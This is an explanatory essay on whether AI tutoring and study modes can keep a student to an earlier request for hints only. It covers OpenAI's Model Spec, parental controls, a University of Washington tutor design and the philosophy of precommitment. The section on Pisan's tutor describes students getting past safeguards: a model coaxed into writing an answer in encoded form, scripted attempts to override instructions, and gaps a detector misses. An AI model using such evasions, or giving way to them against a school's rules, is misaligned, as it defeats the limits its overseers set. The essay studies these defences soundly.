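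On the web, a student turns on study mode by typing "@study" and selecting Study from the suggestions, which puts a Study token in the message box. To turn it off, she places the cursor next to the token and presses Backspace, as OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains.

Study mode offers some resistance while it is on. Before the launch, testers at Common Sense Media, an organization that advises parents on technology, asked for a paragraph on *To Kill a Mockingbird* with a few typos, so that it would sound like a ninth-grader. Ordinary ChatGPT complied. In study mode, ChatGPT declined and offered to work on the paragraph with the student. But as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* points out, students can turn the mode off at any time, so answers remain readily available.

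Study mode is looser than Lena's request. Among the prompts that OpenAI suggests is a request for one worked example followed by a similar problem to try. Another comes from a student who already knows the answer and wants to understand it. "Only hints" would rule out the first and possibly the second, so on this point study mode fits the evidence on learning better than her own wording does. OpenAI also warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer. (How well models hold out against a student who keeps pushing is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

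### Who has held the key

When study mode launched in July 2025, only the user could turn it on or off, which OpenAI listed as a key feature under "Flexibility". Its vice president of education, Leah Belsky, told TechCrunch that the company wasn't offering parents or administrators a way to lock students into the mode but might explore one later, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* told parents that students had to actively choose the mode and that regular ChatGPT was still available.

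Parents got some control a year later. IT Brief UK reported in July 2026 that parents could make study mode the default for new chats on a teenager's linked account. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users it identifies as under 18. It includes "Study hours", weekly scheduled times when new chats start in study mode.

By autumn, administrators of certain workspaces in ChatGPT Edu, the edition for educational institutions, could require study mode for regular conversations. When they do, the Study selector disappears, so the student has no token to delete.

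Estonia has gone further by building the limit into a separate product. Its national programme, AI Leap, gives students an app based on ChatGPT that Apolitical describes as behaving very differently from the commercial version. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app prompt students with questions instead of simply giving answers, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

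### Can a teenager undo their own Study hours?

Study hours look like the closest thing on the market to what Lena did. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that teens or parents can choose these times, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the same. Suppose Tom, who is sixteen, has nothing due and picks 7 to 10 pm on weekdays. The mode is then already on when he sits down tired on Wednesday evening.

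OpenAI's help pages differ on who sets Study hours. *ChatGPT for Teens* says that teenagers or a linked parent can choose them. The page on study mode calls Study hours a parental-control schedule and mentions only a parent or guardian managing it. The most likely explanation is that a teenager with no linked parent sets the hours, and that a parent who links an account can take them over.

If Tom set the schedule himself, he can probably undo it whenever he likes. OpenAI describes no waiting period or lock for a self-set schedule. The restriction in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* applies to settings managed by a parent, which teenagers can't change while the accounts are linked. Tom would at least have to open the settings menu, a slightly higher barrier than Lena faces, because OpenAI doesn't allow changes to Study hours from inside a conversation.

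Tom may not need to change the schedule. OpenAI says the Study selector disappears in university workspaces that require the mode, but it doesn't say this about Study hours, which only determine how a new chat starts. If the token is still there at 9 pm, Tom can delete it as he could at any other time, and a schedule set by a parent would be just as easy to escape.

Study hours also leave several kinds of chat alone:

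- Existing conversations keep their previous settings, so Tom can go back to yesterday's chat and ask there.
- Projects, which group related chats, are exempt.
- GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT, are exempt too. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in its school workspaces on December 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *K-12 Workspace Settings*. If they disappear from personal accounts as well, this way out will close.

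Temporary Chats are probably another exception, since OpenAI doesn't offer study mode in them. The mandatory mode in university workspaces doesn't cover GPTs or Projects.

A parent who wants a firmer limit can set Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT completely. This stops Tom from getting the answer there, but also from getting hints.

### Handing the key to a parent

Tom can't lock himself into study mode, but he can ask someone else to do it. Either a parent or a teenager can send the invitation that links their accounts, so Tom could invite his mother and ask her to set Study hours from 7 to 10. She would then control a limit that he had chosen, which is a small Ulysses contract.

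Officially, he could get out of the limit by asking her to change the schedule or by unlinking the accounts. He can unlink at any time without her consent, but ChatGPT notifies her if he does, and the embarrassment may be enough to deter many teenagers on an ordinary evening. On a bad night, though, unlinking is a clumsy way to get one algebra answer, because it ends all of her controls and stops her notifications about serious risks to his safety. Texting her to ask her to lift the limit would be better for both of them.

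The arrangement works only if those hours are enforced. If the Study token can still be removed, Tom can delete it without his mother finding out and avoid the embarrassment.

Lena is an adult, so she can't simply do the same. OpenAI ends the link and the parental controls when it identifies an account holder as 18 or older. A parent may be able to send a new invitation after that, but it takes effect only if the student accepts. An adult student might therefore be able to give a parent control, but OpenAI designed the feature for families with teenagers and offers no way to give control to a roommate or a tutor.

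### Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini chatbot has a similar mode called Guided Learning. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has had a learning mode since April 2025, three months before OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT. If a student can turn these modes on and off from a menu, they are no more binding than study mode, whatever their teaching styles.

Schools that use Google's software do have a switch, but it controls whether pupils have the assistant at all. Google says students under 18 can use Gemini in Google Classroom, a platform for assigning and collecting schoolwork, only if an administrator turns it on. They then get a separate interface with study tools tied to their assignments. Turning Gemini off is therefore closer to Quiet hours than to Study hours, and a pupil who wants hints without answers needs a finer control.

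### Four tests

These arrangements can be compared by how hard it is to get out, who can lift the limit, how easily the student can get the answer in another chat or product, and whether the student chose the limit.

| Arrangement | Cost of getting out | Keyholder | Ways around it | Chosen by the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode, turned on by the student | One keystroke | Student | A new chat | Yes |
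| Study hours, set by a teenager | A change in settings, or perhaps one keystroke | Teenager | Old chats, Projects, GPTs, other chatbots | Yes |
| Study hours, set by a linked parent | Asking the parent or unlinking, or perhaps one keystroke | Parent, until the teenager unlinks | Old chats, Projects, GPTs, other chatbots | Only if the teenager asked for it |
| Study mode required by a university | Persuading an administrator | Administrator | Projects, GPTs, other chatbots | No |
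| Estonia's student app | Leaving the app | The national programme | Other chatbots | No |

For the calculus problems, Lena needed an exit cost k of a bit more than a tenth of the effort the whole set takes her, or about 12 minutes of calculus if the set takes two hours. Pressing Backspace takes about a second, so k is very close to zero. Unless switching it off bothers her for some other reason, study mode will hold her only on evenings when she would have done the work anyway.

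How strictly a rule binds a student depends on the easiest way around it, which may not be the official one. Under the university's rule, no administrator is going to answer Lena at 11 pm, but any capable chatbot can solve problem 4, so she can photograph the page, open another app and have the answer within a minute. This makes the strictest arrangement in the table only slightly harder to escape than the loosest. The same applies to the Estonian app as long as students can also reach the chatbots they used before.

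A required study mode could still be more effective than the ease of leaving it suggests, if opening another chatbot feels different from pressing a key. A student may accept whatever the university's assistant gives her but balk at opening a second chatbot purely to get the answer. Only guilt would deter her, though, and it would be a weaker deterrent for students who already have the other app open.

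The table also shows why study modes make poor precommitments. A student who chooses the limit can normally remove it, and if someone else controls its removal, that person has usually imposed it. Lena wanted to choose the limit and give up the power to remove it, and of these arrangements only Tom's invitation to his mother comes close to that.

Turning on study mode isn't necessarily a precommitment, since a student may just like working through questions. Lena's own sentence is a better record of what she wanted than the setting, because turning on the mode doesn't indicate what should happen if she later asks for the answer.

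### What an easy switch can still do

The Study token may still work as a soft commitment, like the savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". It stays in view while Lena types, and she has to remove it deliberately. Some students will find removing it uncomfortable, because it means admitting they have given up on the plan.

A little discomfort can change a close decision. With no limit, Lena does the problems whenever they take less than 9 units of effort. If deleting the token bothers her as much as 0.3 units of effort would, she will do them whenever they take less than 9.3. This would change her decision on the few evenings when the effort is between 9 and 9.3, but not on an ordinary evening, when it is 10.

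Defaults also help with forgetting, which is why some of the Python students' contracts for AI use failed. With study hours, a student who has forgotten the plan by 7 pm still gets guidance when they type their first question. They need willpower only once they start looking for a way out.

Reminders add a little more. If a student in study mode asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. ChatGPT for Teens also has homework reminders, which can point teenagers toward study mode when they seem to be trying to shortcut an assignment. These could help someone who started asking for answers without quite deciding to. They will help Lena less, because she foresaw that she would ask and has presumably heard the argument before.

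Some students don't look at the answer even when they easily can. Half of the programming students never pressed "See Solution", though many of them may not have needed a limit.

### Which mode students choose in a course assistant

In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12,060 conversations between 589 users and a course assistant in three computing courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. The assistant had a homework mode that gave hints, a practice mode that generated exercises and a general mode for everything else. About 54% of the conversations took place in homework mode, which looks encouraging at first.

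But these students weren't choosing freely between hints and answers. When a student in another mode asked a question that matched the stored homework, the assistant prompted them to switch to homework mode. The researchers describe this as a final safeguard against students getting direct answers, so a student had little to gain by staying in general mode. The 54% is also a share of conversations, not students, and about a fifth of all conversations contained no question. The figure gives some support for defaults and reminders, since students used a hint mode when the software steered them there, but it doesn't measure how many would pick hints with an answer button next to them.

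Students can also escape guidance by ignoring it. In the same study, in a sample of conversations where the assistant had ended with a question for the student, students in the two more advanced courses ignored around 70% of the questions. Students in the introductory course answered about 46%. A student in study mode can likewise leave a guiding question unanswered and ask for the next step without turning the mode off.

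### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomized trial of whether study mode helps students learn. The trial included more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off. Two other groups each had access to a different version of study mode. The study sessions before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes, and students took quizzes beforehand so that the researchers could adjust for prior knowledge.

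In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would mean about 69 points if the control group had averaged 60. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the difference from no effect, and technical and onboarding problems had affected how long some of those students studied. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it cited "promising gains in student performance" from its early evaluation, but only the microeconomics result clearly fits that description.

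The microeconomics result is a good reason to think study mode can be useful, but the trial didn't test commitment. OpenAI compared everyone who had been offered study mode with everyone who hadn't, however much they used it. This measures the effect of access, which matters to a university deciding whether to provide the tool. Lena already has access and needs to know whether she would learn more if she couldn't switch the mode off. To test that, the researchers would have had to give every group the same study mode and vary only how hard it was to leave.

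The trial can't show that guidance works better than ready answers, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Some of the gain may come simply from having an AI to ask, as in the Berlin experiment.

The students also had little temptation to seek quick answers. They were preparing for an exam in a timed session and had no homework that a quick answer would have helped them finish sooner. OpenAI stresses that the trial doesn't show whether gains last. It is now working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study that follows nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months and measures, among other things, how long they persist with a difficult task.

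## Can an assistant keep to an earlier instruction under pressure?

The model can hold Lena to her earlier request on Wednesday only if it still receives that request and gives it priority over what she types then. In ChatGPT, the model may well not receive the request, and even if it does, it will usually follow her later message instead. That preference is mostly deliberate, because OpenAI's published rules favor a user's later message over an earlier one.

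### Where Sunday's message is on Wednesday

ChatGPT doesn't keep a separate list of things it has agreed to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, defines the model's input as a conversation, which is a list of messages, each labelled with its sender's role. If Lena returns to Sunday's chat, the model receives the list again, including any instructions from OpenAI, her request, all the hints so far and, at the end, "just give me the answer".

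Her request can drop out of that list when a chat grows too long for the model to process. ChatGPT then shortens the chat with a scheme that favors the newest and most relevant material. Her request is the oldest message but also one of the most relevant, so it could be kept or dropped. A week of calculus probably won't reach the limit, though a semester in one chat might. OpenAI warns that users may not know a chat has been shortened, or which parts the model can still see.

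If she starts a new chat, her request can reach the model only through a feature that carries text from one chat to another. Custom instructions, which the user writes in the settings, apply to new chats, so she could put her rule there word for word. Memory, which draws on details from earlier chats, is less exact. A memory such as "Lena prefers hints in calculus" would keep her preference but omit "even if I ask for the answer".

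The model's input may not show that three days have passed, either. The message fields OpenAI lists include the sender's role and the content, but not the time.

### Two instructions from the same person

The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, in an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (rules that nobody can override), system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the app), user, and guideline (defaults that are easily overridden). A higher level overrides a lower one, and an instruction stops applying if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". Both of Lena's messages are at the user level, so the later one applies.

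Under OpenAI's definition, an earlier message is "superseded" if a later one contradicts or overrides it, with no exception for an earlier message written in anticipation of the contradiction. This weakens the argument that a student's demand for an answer can't supersede an earlier request about how to treat that demand, though the argument gains some support from the fact that OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

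Under the rules, Lena's request still applies when her later messages are vaguer. When it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, the model should assume the earlier context still matters. So if Lena writes "I'm stuck on 4", the model should give her a hint rather than the answer.

OpenAI gives no authority to the assistant's own messages, tool outputs or quoted text. An earlier promise by ChatGPT to withhold answers from a student therefore wouldn't bind it.

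OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes reorganizing it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

One addition that matters for Lena is a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to this context without letting it override the details of a request. A stored preference for hints could then shape the reply to a vague question but couldn't cancel an explicit demand for the answer.

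The other addition nearly describes her. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a user might recognize on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made.

That warning doesn't quite fit Lena. OpenAI is worried about a model that guesses what someone "really" wants, but Lena made her decision explicit on Sunday. Still, the passage doesn't support anything stronger than a reminder. On the most natural reading, ChatGPT should mention Sunday's request, perhaps ask whether she still wants to keep to it, and give her the answer if she doesn't.

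OpenAI has a general reason for not going further. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command rather than autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. A model that refused Lena because it had concluded she would learn more would, in a small way, be pursuing that goal autonomously.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behavior the company wants from Claude and is central to training it. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Claude's response on Wednesday should therefore depend more on how a sensible reader would interpret both of Lena's messages, which also makes it harder to predict. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document.

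### Why a school's rule outranks the student's demand

Suppose a school's tutoring app includes the instruction "never give full solutions". As a developer instruction, this outranks a user instruction such as "just give me the answer", so the model should refuse, however often the pupil asks. OpenAI gives developers so much latitude partly because it trusts that apps with overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. That is a weak justification in a school, where pupils usually can't choose their tutor. The school's responsibility for teaching them is a better one.

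The same ranking presumably applies to study mode. Its instructions come from OpenAI, so they outrank Lena's demand as long as she leaves the mode on.

The ranking depends on where someone types an instruction, and the same person can type as both developer and user. OpenAI notes that some developers also use what they build, and it counts people who create custom GPTs as developers. Lena could therefore make a custom GPT on Sunday with the instruction "hints only, even if the user asks for the answer" and then use it as an ordinary user, and that instruction would outrank her later demand.

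This is probably the firmest limit she can set by herself with OpenAI's ordinary tools, but she can get around it in about a minute at most by editing the instruction or opening a normal chat. It would take a delay of about 12 minutes to keep her working on an ordinary evening.

### How well do models follow these rules?

A model follows OpenAI's rules if it gives Lena the answer after she insists, but breaks them if it gives the answer to a pupil whose school has forbidden it. Better rule-following, which most tests measure, would therefore make a school's limit more reliable but not Lena's. It might even make hers less reliable, if some models now stick to an early message merely out of inertia.

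Models don't follow their developers' rules perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged with both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its Model Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. One of each developer's own models served as the judge, so this was a fairly basic test of whether a company's models meet its own standards. In March 2026 OpenAI published its own test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Both projects measure adherence to the developer's rules, not how long a model will keep to a user's request while that same user argues against it.

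*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) reports an informal test of AI tutoring from October 2025. The researchers manually held dozens of conversations with the learning modes of the time, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that all three tended to miss the student's context, ask multiple-choice questions and "give away answers". They did not report how often this happened, and the companies behind all three have since released much stronger models. Two of the three researchers worked for Polygence, a tutoring company that was training a competing model.

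Perczel and colleagues' explanation may have held up better over time than their observations. They say companies train chatbots on examples from people who were told to make each reply as complete as possible and the conversation as short as possible. A tutor who withholds an answer gives a less complete reply and makes the conversation longer. Polygence had spent months refining the instructions for a GPT-4 tutor to overcome this, and found that even the number and placement of questions remained inconsistent.

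### A tutor with the limit outside the model

A more recent design doesn't leave the decision to the model that talks to the student. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two data-structures courses at the University of Washington Bothell. The tutor has the answer, and the student can see that it does, but it must withhold the answer while still being useful.

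Pisan divides help into eight levels:

| Level | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| H0 | Encourage the student, adding nothing new |
| H1 | Put the problem in clearer terms |
| H2 | Name the idea or course material that applies |
| H3 | Prompt the next step with a question |
| H4 | Explain in prose how to go about it, with no code |
| H5 | Solve a different problem as an example |
| H6 | Outline the code but leave out the key lines |
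| H7 | Give the whole solution |

Before each reply, the policy core sets the maximum level of help. It is ordinary code with no language model, and it never receives the student's words, so pleading can't change the result. It uses records such as the student's mastery of the topic, and sets a lower limit for stronger students so that they have to struggle a little. During an exam, it allows almost no help. Only an instructor can turn on full solutions, and even an instructor can't do so during an exam.

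A student can raise the ceiling in one modest way, by showing some faulty code, which raises it to at least H4. A separate, small language model labels each message to check for this. A student who fools that model might get a description of the approach, but not a solution.

The main model then writes a reply, with the ceiling in its instructions. A second piece of ordinary code, the detector, scans the reply for C++ solutions and removes them. When the ceiling allows no code, the detector removes even the first line of a function. It also decodes disguised text, because a student once got the model to write the answer in an encoded form. But it misses solutions written in plain prose, in another programming language, or split across several blocks.

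A third check covers some of those gaps. On risky turns, another language model compares the draft with the ceiling and can send it back for revision. That model doesn't receive the student's message either, so the student can't influence it directly.

### What Pisan tested

Pisan tested the system with scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding the code, one made excuses such as "my TA said it is fine", and one tried to override the model's instructions. A stronger language model then graded the roughly two dozen turns in each run.

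In the first run, the tutor seemed to stay within its ceiling only 54% of the time. About half of the apparent violations were grading errors, made because the grader hadn't received the course materials that the tutor was citing, so the true figure was about 77%. It rose to 96% after Pisan made the detector stricter, among other fixes, and reached 100% in the final run. In one of the last leaks to be fixed, the tutor gave no code but told the student exactly which symbol was wrong.

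The difference between 77% and 96% matters a lot when a student keeps asking. If every demand had the same independent chance of success, a student who asked five times would get more help than allowed at least once with these probabilities:

- at 77% compliance, 1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%
- at 96% compliance, 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

Many of these breaches would reveal only a fragment of code, not the whole solution. Real demands also aren't independent, since refusing four times may make a model either more or less likely to refuse a fifth.

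The final 100% is encouraging, but it comes from only 24 turns. A tutor that failed one turn in ten would still pass all 24 about 8% of the time. Pisan had also fixed the system's failures on these same scripts, so new scripts would be a harder test. Pisan argues that a prompt alone isn't enough, which fits Polygence's experience. But the supervising code was already there in the first run, so the figures don't show how much worse a tutor with only a prompt would have done.

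The runs also measured how often the judge wrongly sent back replies to honest requests for help. The rate fell from 43% at the start to zero by the end. Pisan treats excessive refusal as a failure because frustrated students will return to ordinary chatbots. No real students took part in these tests, and nobody has yet measured whether the tutor improves learning. Pisan plans a controlled study that will test students without the tutor two weeks after the teaching.

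### What would have to change for Lena

OpenAI's chain of command doesn't stop a developer from offering students this kind of limit. The app could add Lena's rule to its own instructions, which would give the rule priority over what she types later. But Pisan's system assumes that an instructor is in charge, so several parts would have to change for this use.

The student would need to set the limit outside the chat, because the policy core ignores everything she types to the tutor. She needs it to do that on Wednesday, but it would also ignore her request on Sunday. A short form could record which problems the limit covers, when it ends and the highest level of help she wants. Filling it in would also make her be more precise. "Only hints" clearly allows H3 and forbids H7, but she might not have considered whether it allows H5, a worked example on a different problem.

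Someone would also have to hold the key. If Lena could lift the limit on the same form at 11 pm, she would have a study mode with a slower switch. The app could make her wait until morning or let a friend decide. (Whether it may refuse to let her withdraw her own rule is the subject of the next section.)

Calculus would need a different detector, because a calculus answer doesn't look like C++ code. It may be a single number in the middle of a sentence, so the app could catch it only by solving the problem first and comparing. Even then, the app would have to recognize 3/2, 1.5 and "one and a half" as the same answer, and it might block a good hint that contains 1.5 for another reason.

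The student can't persuade the policy core because it never receives her words. The design depends on this feature, but it is also the hardest part to adapt. The core can't take account of a misprint in problem 4, or of the fact that Lena has solved the problem and only wants to compare answers. A student in Pisan's course can take a problem like that to the instructor, who can switch the limit off, but no instructor controls Lena's limit. If the app let a model read her reasons and lift the limit when they were good, it could help her with the misprint, but she could also try inventing a reason whenever she was tired.

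## Does the earlier request have authority over the later one?

A developer could give Lena's rule priority over anything she types on Wednesday, but would need a reason to give Sunday's request more weight than Wednesday's demand, since the same adult wrote both. Philosophers have offered several such reasons, and also good reasons to favor the later demand. Most of their examples concern dementia, amputation, slavery or a family estate, and the arguments on both sides get weaker when only one evening of calculus is at stake.

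### Wanting to want to work

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. On Wednesday, Lena wants to be finished and also wants to understand calculus. Her "will", in Frankfurt's sense, is whichever desire moves her to act. She may also want a particular one of them to be her will. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a course handout, as "a wanting that something be your will". Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes the drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him.

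If Lena is like the addict, her earlier request has a strong claim to authority over the later one. On Sunday, she said which desire she wanted to act on, while her later demand only expresses the desire that is strongest at 11 pm.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire. If we need one to settle which first-order desire represents the person, we may need a third-order desire to settle whether the second-order one does, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series stops where the person identifies wholeheartedly with one side. Scanlon noticed that Frankfurt's concern had shifted over the years from moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. Lena might do well to aim at that ideal, but it seems a weak reason to refuse her an answer.

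The theory also has a problem with timing, because Frankfurt ranks desires by level and not by date. If Lena thinks at 11 pm that she has done enough and is content to stop, her second-order volition has changed along with her first-order desire. Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, makes the related objection that an account that bases the authority of commitments on the person's own will can't easily explain why they bind her in cases of self-betrayal. On such an account, if Lena has stopped caring, she has nothing left to betray. So on Frankfurt's account, the earlier request is good evidence of what she endorses, but it has no authority beyond that.

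### When the earlier choice is the last competent one

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives earlier choices more weight. He defends "precedent autonomy", the right of a competent person to decide how others will treat them once they are no longer competent. His main example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. Dworkin imagines that, while she was well, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thinks doctors should follow it because, although Margo still has an interest in pleasant experiences, she can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole a good one.

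Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people know little about living with dementia when they write such instructions, and can't revise them once they find out. Doctors who followed the instructions would sacrifice a contented patient's interests because of guesses made by someone who had never been in her position. Dworkin answers that Margo's contentment doesn't settle whether doctors should follow her instructions, because that question concerns her life as a whole, which she can no longer consider.

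Dresser's objection carries over to Lena, who wrote her request before she had looked at the problems. Dworkin's answer doesn't, because Lena at 11 pm can still think about her exam, her degree and her life. Dworkin accepts this limit. In another of the book's examples, a Jehovah's Witness signs a statement refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks, respect for his autonomy doesn't require doctors to ignore him. (Whether this carries over to the instructions psychiatric patients write for a future crisis comes up in the next section.)

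### The side that plans

*Ulysses and the Sirens*, by Jon Elster, defends self-binding without assuming that anyone loses competence. Ulysses knew he wasn't rational enough to resist the Sirens unaided, so he had himself tied up, achieving indirectly what a perfectly rational person could have achieved directly. Similarly, a student who knows she gives in at night is acting sensibly when she asks the assistant in advance to withhold answers.

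Elster also suggested a test for which side of a divided person is authentic. According to Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Elster observed that one side typically plans ahead and tries to limit the other's options, while the other thinks only about the current episode. He took this asymmetry as a reason to side with the planner. Lena fits the description well. On Sunday she wrote a clause about Wednesday, but on Wednesday she isn't trying to stop herself from writing such clauses in future.

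Someone can plan carefully and still be wrong. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose control over their eating challenges the usual tendency to sympathize with abstinence. A student might likewise make a detailed but misguided plan to work without answers until three every morning.

Elster also came to doubt parts of this picture. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) discusses the "traditional claim" that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot ones. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster notes that people may also precommit *to* anger to get their way. Lena may not have been calm on Sunday either. If she had just got a bad quiz mark, guilt could have distorted her judgment as much as tiredness did on Wednesday.

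Elster's larger change of mind was about constitutions, which many writers have described as a nation's way of binding itself. By 2000, he thought the historian Jens Arup Seip was closer to the truth in saying that in politics people only ever try to bind others. That doubt applies to limits a school sets for its students, but much less to Lena's limit, because she asked for it and has to live with it herself. It would apply more if Lena on Sunday and Lena on Wednesday were different people.

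### Who does the work on Wednesday?

The simplest argument for the later demand is that Lena has to do the work on Wednesday and knows the most about it then. She knows how tired she is and how many hints she has already used, which she could only guess at when she wrote the request.

A defender of the request can answer that the decision affects Lena in the exam as well as on Wednesday. And if her demand comes only from present bias, she has learned nothing new since Sunday. This answer is fair only if the evening is going roughly as she expected.

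In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the best-known argument against letting people give up their freedom by contract. He argues that society shouldn't enforce an agreement to sell oneself into slavery, because we leave people's choices alone for the sake of their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it. Lena gives up far less. She can still close the laptop, work with a friend or use another chatbot, so Mill's argument hardly applies to her.

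A passage in Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) fits her better. Mill generally presumed that people are the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best in the distant future. The presumption rests on personal experience, and an irrevocable decision made in advance can't change even after experience shows it was wrong.

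Lena could reply that she has plenty of experience with Wednesday evenings, and that three days isn't distant. Both points seem right, which leaves Mill's objection strong against a semester-long limit she can't revoke, but weak against a revocable one that covers a single problem set.

### Ahab's leg

Schelling asked which side a bystander should take when a person wants opposite things at different times. His lecture opens with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to, in clear language and knowing what an untreated wound would do to him. The sailors ignore him, and afterwards he bears them no grudge.

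Schelling first thought Ahab's case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards for burning his infected leg. Then he wondered what the thanks would prove, since someone who isn't about to be burned can be brave about burning. If the other leg were also infected and needed the same treatment, the patient might take back his thanks for fear that the sailors would treat them as permission to do it again. Schelling concluded that there is no way to calculate whether the pain was worth it, so people who side with the Ahab who wants to live are simply taking sides.

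If Lena thanks the assistant on Thursday for refusing her, her thanks are some evidence that she meant her earlier request. But the same doubt applies, because she gives them after the work is over.

Schelling also pointed out that the discussion is biased, because "I write only when I am awake" and nobody represents the self that would rather stay in bed. People who decide during working hours how an assistant should treat tired students have the same bias.

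Schelling thought that in everyday cases people do side with the person who asked for help in advance, since they will have to face that person the next day. This is easy when someone is half asleep, freezing or drunk, because part of their judgment is missing. But Schelling found procrastination and abandoned plans harder. Some good intentions fail because the person was never very serious about them, and some people who bound themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice would find it boring and regret it. Lena's calculus is probably one of these harder cases, like piano practice.

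### Could Lena be two people?

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives the most famous argument that an earlier request can keep its authority after the person who made it tries to cancel it. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he later asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only his "later self".

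In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man she married, who is no longer there.

This depends on Parfit's view that being the same person over time consists of bodily and psychological continuity. The direct psychological links are memories of particular experiences, intentions that someone later carries out, and lasting traits of character. Parfit calls having these links *connectedness*, which comes in degrees. When the links are weak, it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit claims that this view makes such moral conclusions more plausible, not that they follow from it.

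All these links are still strong after three days. Lena remembers writing the request, still intends to pass the exam and has the same character. Parfit speaks of earlier selves only when someone's character, convictions or style of life have changed markedly, and being tired isn't such a change. If three days were enough to make someone a new person, hardly any promise would still bind after that time. Lena will also probably agree with her earlier request again on Thursday morning, whereas the Russian's young self doesn't come back.

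The two-person view wouldn't do much to support the earlier request anyway. On that view, Lena couldn't release the assistant on Wednesday, because it would have made its promise to someone else. But the first Lena would also have no right to decide how the second spends her evening. Parfit notes that a person who promises on behalf of all their later selves might plausibly bind only their present self. If the two Lenas were different people, the assistant would be making one student do extra work because another had asked it to.

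### The release problem

If Lena is one person, the earlier request runs into a difficulty about promises. Suppose the assistant answers her on Sunday, "I'll stick to hints." Treat this as a promise, and the argument goes as follows:

1. The assistant made the promise to Lena, so Lena is the promisee.
2. A promisee of sound mind can release whoever made the promise.
3. On Wednesday, Lena is still the promisee, and she is of sound mind.
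4. So she can release the assistant, and once she does, the promise gives it no reason to refuse.

Parfit accepts the second step for ordinary cases and adds that, on this common view, the content of a commitment can't stop the promisee from waiving it. The exception is clouded judgment. Someone who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes may not be able to cancel the request by begging, because of their addiction. Parfit lists extreme stress, extreme pain and the extraordinary temptation of Odysseus as similar cases. A student's wish to go to bed is much milder than any of these.

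Thomas Hobbes (1651) similarly argues in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that a sovereign isn't subject to the civil laws, because he can repeal any that trouble him. More generally, "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." On this view, Lena's request was only a statement of what she wanted on Sunday.

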